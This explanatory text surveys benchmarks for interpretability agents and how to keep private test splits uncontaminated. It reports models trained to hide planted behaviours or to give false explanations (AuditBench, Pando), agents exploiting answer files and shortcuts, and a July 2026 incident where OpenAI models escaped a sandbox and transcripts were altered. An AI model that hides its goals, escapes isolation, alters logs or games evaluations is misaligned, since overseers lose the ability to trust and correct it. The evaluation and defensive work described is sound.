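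*FIND* (2023) was an early benchmark that tested language-model agents on functions whose structure was already known. An agent couldn't look inside a function, so it chose inputs, such as the names of countries, saw the outputs, and wrote a description. *FIND* concluded that language models alone were unlikely to automate even high-level interpretability tasks reliably, though that conclusion applies to the models of 2023. Later benchmarks kept the design but replaced the functions with transformers, which have components to explain.

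### Compiling a program into a transformer

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer's components can do. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. A select-aggregate operation picks out some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does.

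Their main example is a program called frac_prevs, which calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0 in a variable called is_x, then averages is_x over the positions up to and including the current one.

| | "c" | "x" | "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fraction so far | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

At the third token, a head that gives each token a weight of 1/3 outputs (0 + 1 + 0)/3, which is the right answer.

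Tracr compiles a program roughly as follows:

1. It draws the program as a graph with one node per operation, and works out which values each variable can take.
2. It translates each node into an MLP block or an attention head, using a library of hand-built parts.
3. It assigns these to layers, so that each one comes after whatever it depends on.
4. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, which no other variable uses, and writes out the weights.

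The compiled frac_prevs model alternates two attention layers with two MLP layers. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. The first MLP calculates is_x, and one head in the second attention layer calculates the fraction. This circuit is known with certainty because the compiler built it.

The mechanism in this compiled model is also too easy to find. The model's residual stream has 14 dimensions: 12 hold the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the answer. An agent that printed the stream would see each variable in its own dimension. Most weights in a compiled model are zero, unlike those in a trained model, so success on compiled models would be weak evidence of success on trained ones.

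### Retraining it to look natural

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary, randomly initialised transformers to follow the compiled programs. These transformers had more heads than the programs needed. The researchers assigned each program variable to one component, choosing heads at random from the same layer. In their frac_prevs model, they assigned the fraction to head 1.2, which an agent could not infer from the program.

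Training a network on the right outputs alone would not be enough, because it could find a different method. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained it on swaps, which work like activation patching. Write $\mathrm{Swap}(M, b, s, V)$ for the output of model $M$ on input $b$ when part $V$ takes the value it would have on another input, $s$. Let $H$ be the compiled program, $L$ the new transformer, and $\Pi(V)$ the component assigned to variable $V$. The first loss is

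$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{Swap}(H,b,s,V),\ \mathrm{Swap}(L,b,s,\Pi(V))\big).$$

It is small when a swap in the transformer has the same effect as the matching swap in the program. Suppose $b$ is "c x a" and $s$ is "x c c". Swapping is_x in the program replaces 0, 1, 0 with 1, 0, 0, so the output changes from 0, 1/2, 1/3 to 1, 1/2, 1/3. The transformer must give the same new output when its first MLP receives the values from "x c c".

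This loss is the core of an older method called interchange intervention training. Its weakness is that it never touches the components with no assigned variable, so those can quietly do part of the work. Gupta and colleagues added a second loss to stop this:

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{Swap}(L,b,s,U)\big),$$

where $U$ is an unassigned component and $y_b$ is the right output for $b$. Swapping the output of a spare head must leave the answer at 0, 1/2, 1/3. They call the combination strict interchange intervention training, and add an ordinary loss on the outputs without any swap. In their tests, the older method left some unassigned components with large effects on the output, and the strict one didn't.

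The 16 main models were trained until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. Training each one usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics card. The full collection has 86 models, nearly all from Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and 59 came from an earlier benchmark.

The weights of the retrained models look much more like those of naturally trained networks. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that a circuit-finding method had rejected and measured the damage. The results for the retrained models were closer than those for the compiled models to the results for natural models doing the same tasks. The retrained models are still tiny, and each does only one task. Natural models often store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Gupta and colleagues say their models have too few features to show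 this.

The training also leaves a gap in the answer, because it controls what a component's output causes, but neither loss depends on how the component computes that output. The program calls for a head that attends equally to all the tokens so far. The retrained head probably does this too, since a plain average is the simplest way for one head to get a fraction. But an evaluator should measure the attention pattern in the retrained model before marking an agent wrong for describing a pattern that differs from the program's.

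### From program to role labels

InterpBench records which component carries which variable, but it has no descriptions to grade explanations against. Khan and colleagues added them in June 2026 to make AgenticInterpBench. They left out the two IOI tasks, because an agent might recite what it remembered about the IOI circuit, and kept the other 84 circuits, which have 163 components in total.

For each component, they looked up the assigned variable, found the line of the program that defines it, and wrote a one-sentence note about its role. They also gave it one of five tags.

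| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Detects a property of one token and gives a yes-or-no signal | MLP | 15 |
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position into something other than yes or no | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals | MLP | 33 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Head | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Head | 11 |

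In frac_prevs, the first MLP carries is_x, so it is an indicator, and it is annotated as computing whether the token at each position is "x". Head 1.2 carries the average, so it is an aggregator. The agent gets the model, the two component names, and five examples of inputs and outputs, but not the program or the notes.

When HyVE ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, it compared the MLP's output on different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the outputs for other tokens, which differed from each other by at most 0.07. HyVE proposed that the MLP detects "x", then patched the output for an "x" with the output for a "c". This produced about 97% of the change expected if the token had stopped being an "x", and the reverse patch produced about 99%. HyVE labelled the component an indicator, and its description matched the note. It got only partial credit for the head, because it described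 the head as favouring "x" tokens.

Across the benchmark, no model came out best on everything:

| Model driving HyVE | Tag accuracy | Description score | Task accuracy | Cost of all 84 circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | $148 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | $34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | $77 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | about 10 GPU-hours |

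The description score is the most informative of the three accuracy columns. An agent can guess many of the tags from the component type alone, and the examples help with the overall task, but to describe a component well, the agent has to explain what that component does in this program. Even the best models earned less than 60% of the available credit. Many of the failures came late in the process. Qwen often used up its three hypotheses for a component without finding one that its tests supported. Claude settled on a supported hypothesis more often than any other model.

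### New circuits, familiar algorithms

Khan and colleagues argue that the variety of tasks makes an agent less likely to have memorised the circuits. That is true of the head numbers, which depend on a random assignment, but less so of the components' roles. Lindner and colleagues published frac_prevs in January 2023, with a diagram showing that an MLP calculates is_x and a head then takes the average. A model that remembers the Tracr paper could describe both components correctly without loading the network.

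An agent usually wouldn't need to remember a published explanation. The tasks include counting, sorting and matching, and there is often one obvious way to write a short program for them. The circuits are also small, averaging 1.94 components, and some have only one. If a circuit has one component, an agent that works out the task from the examples has also worked out what the component does. A new network trained on a textbook algorithm has no published explanation to recall, but an agent can still guess how it works.

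An evaluator can make guessing harder by writing programs with stranger rules, such as marking every token that follows two vowels unless the sequence began with "q". Such rules are in principle no harder to compile. But an agent may still infer the rule from the examples, so strangeness alone helps less than it seems to.

A better option is the paired test suggested earlier, in which two models do the same task by different methods. Here an evaluator only has to write two programs. Suppose the task is to say, at each position, whether there have been more "x" tokens than "y" tokens so far:

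| | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| First head | Fraction of tokens that are "x" | Fraction of tokens that are "x" |
| Second head | Fraction that are "y" | Fraction that are "x" or "y" |
| Final MLP | Is the first fraction larger? | Is the first more than half of the second? |

The two programs always give the same answer, because there are more "x" tokens than "y" tokens exactly when "x" makes up more than half of the two combined. They also need the same types of component in the same order. No number of input-output examples could tell them apart, and most guessers would describe the first program both times. Patching could distinguish the models, because replacing the second head's output with its output on a sequence with more "x" tokens but the same number of "y" tokens can change the answer in the second model and shouldn't in the first. The evaluator would need to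 confirm this in the retrained models before using the pair.

### Planted decision rules

With a semi-synthetic circuit, the evaluator knows the correct answer for certain, but the model is unrealistic. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, to follow a hidden rule.

The model makes yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or flagging a policy violation. Each case has ten fields, such as a car's colour, price and mileage. The model's rule is a random decision tree that uses between one and four of these fields. With a tree of depth three, for example, the model might flag a violation when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk estimate is above 70, and ignore the other seven fields. Because the trees are random, an agent can't work them out from common sense about cars or policy.

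Zhong and colleagues trained some models only to give the decision, and others to also explain it faithfully by naming the fields the rule uses. They trained the rest to give the right decision with a false explanation, taken from a second tree that shares no fields with the first. They trained 20 models for each combination of tree depth, type of explanation and scenario, 720 in total. Including extra models for side experiments, they have released more than 1,000.

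In the test, GPT-5.1 sees ten cases with the target model's decisions and writes a rule. Depending on the condition, it also gets the output of one interpretability tool on those ten cases. A second model, GPT-4.1, then applies the rule to 90 new cases. The score is how often GPT-4.1 correctly predicts the target model's decision, so nobody has to judge the wording of an explanation.

| What GPT-5.1 received besides the ten cases | Model gives no explanation | Faithful explanation | False explanation |
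|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Each figure has a 90% interval of roughly two points either side. Only two tools reliably helped, gradients and relevance patching, and they helped by only a few points. Gradients measure how strongly a small change to each field would push the model towards yes or no, and relevance patching refines the same idea.

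The other tools seem to have measured the wrong thing. Zhong and colleagues checked what made each tool's score for a field vary. Whether the planted rule used the field explained 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but only 2% in scores from the logit lens. Which field was being scored explained 47% of the variation for the logit lens. An agent can't work out the rule from scores that hardly change with it.

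### When the model can simply tell the agent

The faithful column shows what Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder. If the target model will state its rule when asked, an agent with interpretability tools may get the right answer just by asking. Unless a benchmark controls for this, the tools will get the credit. In *Pando*, asking a faithful model gave 81.8%, slightly more than the best tool.

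They also proved a limit on what a tool can add. Suppose someone already has the ten labelled cases and the model's explanation, and makes the best possible use of them. If $G$ is the most accuracy that the tool's output could add, then

$$G \le \sqrt{I/2}.$$

Here $I$ is the information that the tool's output gives about the model's decision on a new case, beyond what the labelled cases, the explanation and the new case already give. If $I$ is zero, no agent can gain anything from the tool. Otherwise the limit is loose, because a gain of five percentage points requires only 0.005 nats. An evaluator should therefore compare an agent that has the tools with one that lacks them but sees the same cases and can ask the same questions.

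Zhong and colleagues also tested another shortcut, a simple program that never looks inside the model. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten labelled cases, and has them vote on each new case. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, only 0.2 points behind relevance patching on models that explain themselves falsely. The comparison is a little unfair to the tools, because the program is built on the assumption that the answer is a decision tree, and GPT-5.1 isn't told this. But an agent that has read about *Pando* would have the same information, so the program is a sensible baseline for guessing.

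The tools look more useful when the agent is scored on identifying which fields the rule uses. On a scale that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields, relevance patching scored 78.4 without explanations, compared with 68.0 for the voting program and 61.6 for the ten cases alone. Knowing the right fields doesn't always improve predictions, because the agent still has to find the thresholds.

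The difficulty of the rules also matters. With one field in the rule, GPT-5.1 scored 94.4% from the cases alone, which leaves little room for a tool to help. With four fields, every method scored about 60%, not far above chance. A tree of that depth has 16 branches, and ten random cases would reach only seven or eight on average. Most of the useful comparisons therefore come from rules with two or three fields. An evaluator building a similar test should check the difficulty of its rules before training hundreds of models.

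*Pando* differs from the tests of circuit explanation in two ways. Its agents don't choose their experiments, so it measures their tools more than their ability to investigate. Its correct answer is also a rule about the model's behaviour. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the model stores anything like a decision tree, so the answer key can include the fact that logging matters but not which attention head reads it.

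### Planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, planted hidden behaviours closer to what a safety inspector would look for. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly arguing against AI regulation. Using four training methods for each behaviour gave them 56 models. An agent investigates each model and submits up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

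*AuditBench*'s main addition to the design is a second round of training that teaches the model not to disclose the behaviour it has learned. Before this round, models that had learned a behaviour from synthetic documents disclosed it in about 51% of replies to direct questions. Afterwards, the most resistant version did so in about 2%. This blocks the simplest form of the elicitation confounder, but not every form. An agent that could only chat with the models still found the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this above 50% by generating varied prompts, without examining the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues object that *AuditBench* doesn't limit the number of questions an agent can ask, which makes it hard to tell what the interpretability tools contribute.

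Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent to see whether its output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Tools that passed this test often failed to improve the agent's results. An evaluator can use the same check to tell whether an agent failed because it never had the evidence or because it missed evidence it had.

Allowing ten guesses makes the test very sensitive to leaks. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name any ten of them without examining the model. It would be right for 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, well above what the tools achieved. The list is now public, so anyone who reuses the idea needs new behaviours, fewer guesses, or both.

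### Natural circuits newer than the agent

All of these models contain something that a person put there. For a circuit that arose in ordinary training, Khan and colleagues used the one that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". A team that included Ziyu Yao, who also worked on the Khan study, published this circuit in 2025, after the reported training cutoffs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

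Besides the date, the lack of published detail also protected against memorised answers. The 2025 paper identified the circuit but didn't describe each component's role in enough detail for grading, so Khan and colleagues worked out the roles themselves on 99 prompts that the model answers correctly. Some roles were very clear. At the end of the prompt, head 16.21 puts 98% of its attention on A, and disabling it cut accuracy from 100% to 19%. When they patched in the head's output from a prompt with a different A, the model gave the answer to that other sum 98% of the time.

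The roles of other components were less clear. Disabling the MLP in layer 20 cut accuracy to 74%, so it does something useful, but its output didn't correspond to the answer or to the sum of any two of the numbers. Khan and colleagues called it a "latent arithmetic feature builder", a label based mostly on what they had ruled out. An agent that found a more specific role might be right and still lose marks, because the evaluator has no program to check, as there would be with a planted circuit, and can only compare the agent's answer with another set of experiments.

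Three people rated HyVE's explanations of the ten components, and the majority decided:

| Model driving HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

An agent would struggle to explain this circuit by guessing. It could easily guess that something must carry the numbers to the end of the prompt, but not which head carries which number. Two of the five heads that carry numbers are backups, and four of the other components have little or no effect on the answer. Claude's result is therefore fairly good evidence that it analysed the circuit, though ten components from one circuit are a small sample.

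A natural circuit is safe from memorisation for roughly one generation of models. Khan and colleagues released their answer key in June 2026, and the circuit itself had been public since 2025. A model whose training data extends past June 2026 could have seen every role in the key, even if the test hasn't changed. An agent with web access could look up the key immediately.

Training cutoffs are also weaker evidence than they look, because developers report their own and research often appears as a preprint, talk or code repository before the date on the paper. An evaluator should compare the cutoffs of both the agent and the judge with the earliest public mention of the circuit, and run the closed-book probe whatever the comparison shows.

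### Choosing between them

| | Realism | Certainty of the answer | Cost of a new case | How easy it is to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-synthetic circuit | Low: a tiny model with one task | High for what each component carries, lower for how it works | One program, a few GPU-hours and some labelling | Easy for textbook tasks, hard for paired programs |
| Planted rule | Moderate: a real language model with an artificial rule | High for behaviour, none for components | One training run, with no labelling | Ten examples reveal much of a simple rule |
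| Planted behaviour | Fairly high: a large chat model | High for the planted behaviour, none for components | Two rounds of training on a large model | Easy once the list of behaviours is public |
| Recent natural circuit | High | Lowest, because people infer it from experiments | New human research | Depends on the circuit |

An evaluator who wants to grade explanations of individual components has to choose between natural and semi-synthetic circuits (the first and last rows), because planted rules and behaviours have no answer at that level. Semi-synthetic circuits are the better choice for most of the test. The evaluator can make them in large numbers and replace any that leak, but can't replace a natural circuit. A semi-synthetic test built from paired programs would also rule out guessing better than anything available for natural models.

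But the scores may not carry over, and Gemini's poor result on Llama-3-8B is enough to cast doubt on a ranking based only on tiny models. An evaluator should keep at least a few recent natural circuits in the test and report their results separately, so the much larger number of synthetic cases doesn't hide them.

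## Designing and keeping a private test split

An evaluator who trains new circuits has test cases with unpublished answers, but only until someone publishes them. The answers for AgenticInterpBench are already public. Its dataset card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, describes a public file for each of the 84 circuits, containing the program behind the circuit and the role of each component. The card also shows the answers for frac_prevs. A language model trained on these pages could recite the answers, as Claude Opus 4.1 recited the IOI circuit.

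Publishing test cases lets other researchers check the labels and gives developers cases to practise on. Evaluators can publish some cases and keep the rest as a private test split, which they use only for scoring. The private cases have to be new. Hiding half of AgenticInterpBench now wouldn't work, because the answers may already be in training data.

### What to withhold

The evaluator can withhold the answer key, the example prompts, the target model's weights and the program behind the circuit. The program has to stay secret for as long as the key does, because anyone can derive the key from it. If Khan and colleagues had hidden only their role labels, a reader could have rebuilt most of them from the programs and component assignments in InterpBench.

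Hiding the key and the program but releasing the weights gives only partial protection, because developers can study the models by hand, work out the roles and tune an agent to those circuits. The evaluator can prevent this for trained circuits by withholding the weights until the test. The weights of a public model such as Llama-3-8B are already available, so for a natural circuit in such a model the evaluator can hide only the task and the key.

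*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for locating circuits in four public models, rather than agents that explain circuits. It withholds only prompts. Each main task has a public test set and a private one of the same size, with 1,000 prompts in each for IOI but only 50 in each for simple multiple-choice questions. The private IOI prompts use names, objects, places and sentence templates that appear in none of the public ones.

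Developers find circuits using the public prompts, then submit to the MIB leaderboard either an importance score for each part of the model or nine circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. The organisers run the circuits on the private prompts and measure how well they preserve the full model's preference for the right answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run this way, in which three teams submitted eight circuit-finding methods.

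MIB's private split can expose a circuit that works only for particular names, but not one that an agent remembered. To test for recall, an evaluator has to withhold whole mechanisms, because the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is the same whether the sentence is about Mary or Nick. An agent that uploaded the published circuit would therefore lose little on new names. One leading method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, scored 1.85 on the public IOI prompts for GPT-2 small and 1.89 on the private ones, where higher is better.

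### Giving an agent access to the target model

The organiser of a question-answering test can keep the questions on one machine and run each model on them once. But an interpretability agent has to experiment on the target model, so it needs either the weights or some way to query the model.

| Arrangement | What stays hidden from the agent's developers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers download the weights and send back explanations | Answer key and program | They can study the models by hand and edit the agent's answers |
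| The evaluator runs the target model and offers experiments through an interface | Weights as well | The agent can run only the experiments that the interface supports |
| The evaluator runs the agent | Weights, prompts and transcripts as well | The evaluator pays for every run and has to get other people's software working |

An interface suits agents with a fixed set of tools, like the agent Haklay and colleagues built, and it lets the evaluator log every experiment. But an interface that returns activations for any input might reveal enough for someone to train a copy of a tiny transformer, so the evaluator should limit the number of queries. HyVE writes its own code and needs the weights, so the evaluator would have to run HyVE.

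*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) combines self-testing with runs by the organisers. It tests whether AI agents make different hiring, lending and medical decisions when only the name on a profile changes. Developers test their own agents on 48 public profiles and submit the records. If the organisers have access to the model, they run it on 36 private profiles and mark the score as verified. Otherwise, they check that the submitted records reproduce the score and mark it as trace-only. The leaderboard displays the two differently so that readers don't mistake a recalculated score for a private test. All the scores in the paper were self-reported, including the researchers' own, so the private split had not yet produced a verified result.

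If Claude or GPT drives the agent, every prompt and measurement on a private test case goes to the company that serves the model. A commercial judge is a bigger problem because its prompt also includes the answer key. An evaluator can run an open-weight judge locally, or get a written agreement that the company won't store or train on the data. Without either, the evaluator should treat a case as exposed to that company after the first run.

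### Splitting by mechanism and matching difficulty

All the components of a circuit should go in the same split, because each one gives clues about the others. For example, anyone who reads in the public split that the MLP in frac_prevs detects "x" can easily guess that the head averages those detections.

Different versions of a mechanism should also go in the same split. A public circuit that calculates the fraction of tokens equal to "x" reveals most of the answer to a private one that does the same for "y". The IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M should share a split for the same reason, as should two models trained to do one task by different methods. The evaluator can group the circuits into families that share an algorithm, then assign each family to a single split.

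The public and private splits need to be equally difficult, or a lower private score could mean that the private cases were harder. Morla and colleagues sorted their profiles into clear acceptances, clear rejections and borderline cases, and gave the private split the same mix as the original 36 public profiles. But experts who later reviewed the 48 public profiles agreed with only 40 of the labels, so matching on the designers' opinion of difficulty isn't very reliable.

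For circuits, the evaluator can match the two splits on properties that are easier to measure, such as the number of components, the mix of role tags, and the scores of an older agent and a no-evidence baseline. The evaluator can then randomly assign families with similar values to the two splits.

### Fresh cases from a secret seed

A generator can replace a fixed private split. In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) publishes the code that generates the private cases but keeps secret the random seed that determines them, so outsiders can inspect how the test works without seeing its contents.

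The benchmark has 41 families of engineering tasks, such as calculating the current in a short circuit. The generator makes a private case by redrawing the numbers in a public one. It keeps redrawing until a reference program can solve the new case, the grader accepts the solution, and no small change to the solution scores higher.

Trashchenkov tested three agents and found that their public and private scores were broadly consistent. This is some evidence that the generated cases are about as difficult as the public ones. It is weaker evidence about memorisation, because the strongest agents scored near the maximum, which left little room for memorisation to raise their public scores.

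In a version of this design for circuits, the seed has to determine the program as well as the starting weights and head numbers. If it changed only the weights and head numbers, every component would keep the same role, and an agent could reuse a memorised explanation. The program could, for example, combine operations at random into unpublished rules. The evaluator can then build each circuit by the InterpBench method, including its swap tests.

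The seed also has to be long. An eight-digit number has 100 million possible values, and a computer that generates 1,000 programs a second could try them all in about 28 hours. Someone who knew the five input-output examples for a few circuits could search for the seed whose programs match them, and that seed would reveal the whole split. A random 128-bit seed makes this search impossible in practice. The evaluator should also store the trained weights, since the same seed may not reproduce them exactly on different hardware.

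### Committing to a split and watching for leaks

Outsiders can't see a private split, so they have to trust that the evaluator didn't change it after seeing the results. Morla and colleagues reduce the need for trust by publishing a hash of each private item and of the whole file. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and it changes if the data changes even slightly. They also publish the size of the split, its mix of difficulties and the rules they used to build it.

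Publishing the hashes commits the evaluator to the split's contents from that day. Someone still has to see the items to confirm that they match the description, either an independent auditor or others after the evaluator retires the split, and even a perfect match wouldn't show that the answers are right.

The evaluator also needs to add a long random string to each circuit's answer key before hashing it. A circuit with two components has only 25 possible pairs of role tags, so without the string, anyone could hash all 25 and see which one matched. The evaluator can reveal the strings when retiring the split.

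A canary string helps detect leaks. It is a sequence of characters that would almost never occur by chance, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen a file that contains it. Morla and colleagues put a 28-character canary on every private item and search submissions for exact copies and near matches, allowing about four changed characters. They tested the search on 528 pieces of clean text and got no false alarms. The closest match had a similarity of 0.31, far below the threshold of 0.85.

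Morla and colleagues put the same canary string in their private items and their public repository, so a model that reproduces it may have learned it from the repository without ever seeing the private items. Using two canaries would solve this, one for the public files and another that appears only in the private ones. Neither would reveal a leak if someone had paraphrased the answers or removed the string, which is why the researchers describe their canary as a tripwire.

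The evaluator should put the private canary in the answer key and program files, and keep it out of the agent's prompt. If the canary appears in a transcript, the agent either learned it in training or read a file it shouldn't have had access to.

### Limiting submissions and replacing cases

Developers can learn about a private split from their scores. If the evaluator reports which components an agent tagged correctly, and there are five possible tags, a developer needs at most four submissions to find the right tag for every component, because each submission can try a new tag on all of them. If the evaluator reports only the overall score, the developer can still change one tag at a time and see whether the score changes. This takes far more submissions, and rounding the score to the nearest five points makes it even slower.

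Resubmitting also helps a developer who isn't trying to extract answers. Over three runs on 31 tasks, HyVE's task accuracy with Claude had a standard deviation of 0.05, which suggests one of about 0.043 on 42 tasks. If scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Submitting the same agent ten times and keeping the best result would add about 7 points on average.

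It would be sensible to allow each team a few submissions per round and report the average of all of them. There should also be a rule for repeating failed runs. Trashchenkov's system repeats a run only if the infrastructure failed, such as when the connection dropped, and not because the agent gave a poor answer. He also publishes only overall results for private cases, because an agent's solution or the grader's comments could reveal the answer.

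Even private cases become less useful with repeated use. After each round, the evaluator can replace some of them with new cases, move the old ones to the public split, and release their keys, programs and hash strings so that outsiders can check both the commitment and the labels. Keeping some other private cases for the next round lets the evaluator tell whether a change in scores came from the agents or from the new cases. The evaluator should retire a natural circuit as soon as anyone publishes an explanation of it, and any case whose canary appears in a model's output.

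Retiring the split also exposes errors that outsiders could not have reported while it was private. Before then, the evaluator can recheck every case that all agents fail. Trashchenkov found a bug in one of his graders this way.

### How large a gap has to be

If an agent scores higher on the public split than on the private one, it may have memorised public answers. With few circuits, though, a large gap can easily arise by chance.

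Suppose an evaluator builds a test the size of AgenticInterpBench and puts 42 circuits in each split. If the agent's true accuracy is $p = 0.75$ on both, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{42}+\frac{p(1-p)}{42}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.75\times 0.25}{42}} \approx 0.094.$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.185, so the evaluator can't distinguish a gap of less than about 18 points from chance at the usual 95% level. An agent that got 34 public circuits and 27 private ones right would have a gap of 17 points, which is below that threshold.

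Even a real gap of 18 points would pass the threshold only about half the time. A real gap must be about 2.8 standard errors wide to pass the threshold in 80% of tests.

| Circuits in each split | Smallest gap that passes the threshold | Real gap that the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18 points | 26 points |
| 100 | 12 points | 17 points |
| 300 | 7 points | 10 points |
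| 600 | 5 points | 7 points |

These figures assume that the circuits are independent. If several belong to the same family, the test is less precise than it would be with the same number of independent circuits.

InterpBench's circuits usually take one to eight GPU-hours each to train, so training 300 private circuits would take 300 to 2,400 GPU-hours. At the price Khan and colleagues paid to run HyVE on Claude, testing one agent on all 600 circuits would cost about $1,060. A large laboratory could afford this, but an academic group might have to settle for detecting only very large gaps.

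Running the agent several times on each circuit reduces random variation between runs, but not the effect of which circuits happened to land in which split. The evaluator can also run an older model, whose training ended before the public split appeared, on every circuit and check whether the new model's improvement over it is larger on the public split. This mostly removes the effect of one split being harder, because the harder split affects both models. It is also more precise than comparing only the new model's scores on the two splits if the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same circuits (a correlation above 0.5, when their accuracies are similar).

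Comparing more than two sets of scores needs a higher threshold than comparing two. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the range of scores across six demographic groups with the typical difference between two runs. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they mistook for evidence of bias. If scores are normally distributed, chance alone makes the range of six on average 2.25 times the average difference between two. An evaluator would make the same mistake by judging the gap between the best and worst of six test rounds as if there had been only two rounds.

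### What a private split cannot stop

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort contamination into five types by which protections it gets past. They argue that a private test set stops only the first type. The examples in this table apply their types to interpretability agents.

| Type | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The answer key is in the model's training data | Withholding the case |
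| Derivative | The key is private, but the evaluator based it on a published circuit | Using circuits with no published explanation |
| Temporal | Another team explains the circuit after the evaluator writes the test, and the agent's model learns the explanation in training | Checking the literature again before each round |
| Distributional | The circuit is new, but it follows a textbook algorithm that the agent can guess | Testing altered versions, such as paired programs |
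| Acquired | The agent finds the answer during the test | Isolating the agent and reading its transcripts |

The scheme works better as a checklist than as a way to grade other people's reports. Two outside coders applied it to 29 documents, and their chance-corrected agreement on individual items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. Some of the values were low because nearly every document omitted the item, and chance-corrected agreement is unreliable in that case. But for acquired answers, the coders often disagreed about whether the category applied.

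An agent can find the answer in a file in the test environment. AgenticInterpBench's annotation files include variable names such as "is_x", and an agent that saw a name like that in a model's configuration file would know what the component does. The evaluator should rename variables and remove programs, keys and training records before the run. Trashchenkov also runs each agent in a sandbox without access to the grader's code. Like Angulo and colleagues, he says that telling an agent not to look is not a safeguard, because nothing forces it to comply.

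An agent might also be able to download the answers, because HyVE normally connects to an online repository to load AgenticInterpBench's weights. The evaluator can copy the weights to the test machine in advance and block all traffic except calls to the language model. The model's own search tool must also be turned off, since it would run on the provider's servers, where the block doesn't apply.

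Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which also hosts the MIB leaderboard. OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the models' safety settings, and Angulo and colleagues caution that a single incident can't show how often this happens. Investigators disagreed over whether the models had reached an answer key, and found that some transcripts had been altered. An evaluator therefore needs network logs the agent can't edit, and should keep the answer key on a machine the test environment can't reach.

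Finding an exposed file doesn't mean that it affected the score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, look for three things: an available shortcut, evidence that the agent used it, and credit for the result. They measure the effect as

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. If an agent got 0.90 with the annotation files readable and 0.70 after the evaluator removed them, $G$ would be 0.20.

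Shao and colleagues examined 2,385 transcripts from 15 agent benchmarks. Where they could compare scores with and without a shortcut, $G$ ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. These comparisons cover only cases where a shortcut existed, so they don't show how much benchmark scores are inflated on average. In one case, which closely resembles reciting a published circuit, an agent asked to design an efficient procedure for sorting numbers submitted a well-known published solution and got full marks, although its transcript showed no search for one.

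An agent may acquire an answer in one run but not in another, so Angulo and colleagues want evaluators to report with each score whether each of the five types of contamination was controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. For example, in a first run on new private circuits that follow textbook algorithms, with the web blocked and the transcripts reviewed, direct contamination would be controlled. Distributional contamination would not be, because the agent could guess the algorithms. Acquired contamination would be unknown unless the evaluator had also monitored the sandbox for break-outs.

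## Scoring an explanation against a written answer key

On most tests, an agent's score comes from comparing its explanation with a written answer key. The score can be wrong because the key is wrong or because the judge compares the two badly. The evaluator should check the key first, since even a perfect judge will reproduce the key's errors.

### Auditing the key

Haklay and colleagues found doubtful labels in two of their six keys by checking cases where their systems disagreed with the published description. One was the label for head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, the only head listed as a previous-token head in that model's IOI key. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show the head attending to the previous token. The researchers then tested the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

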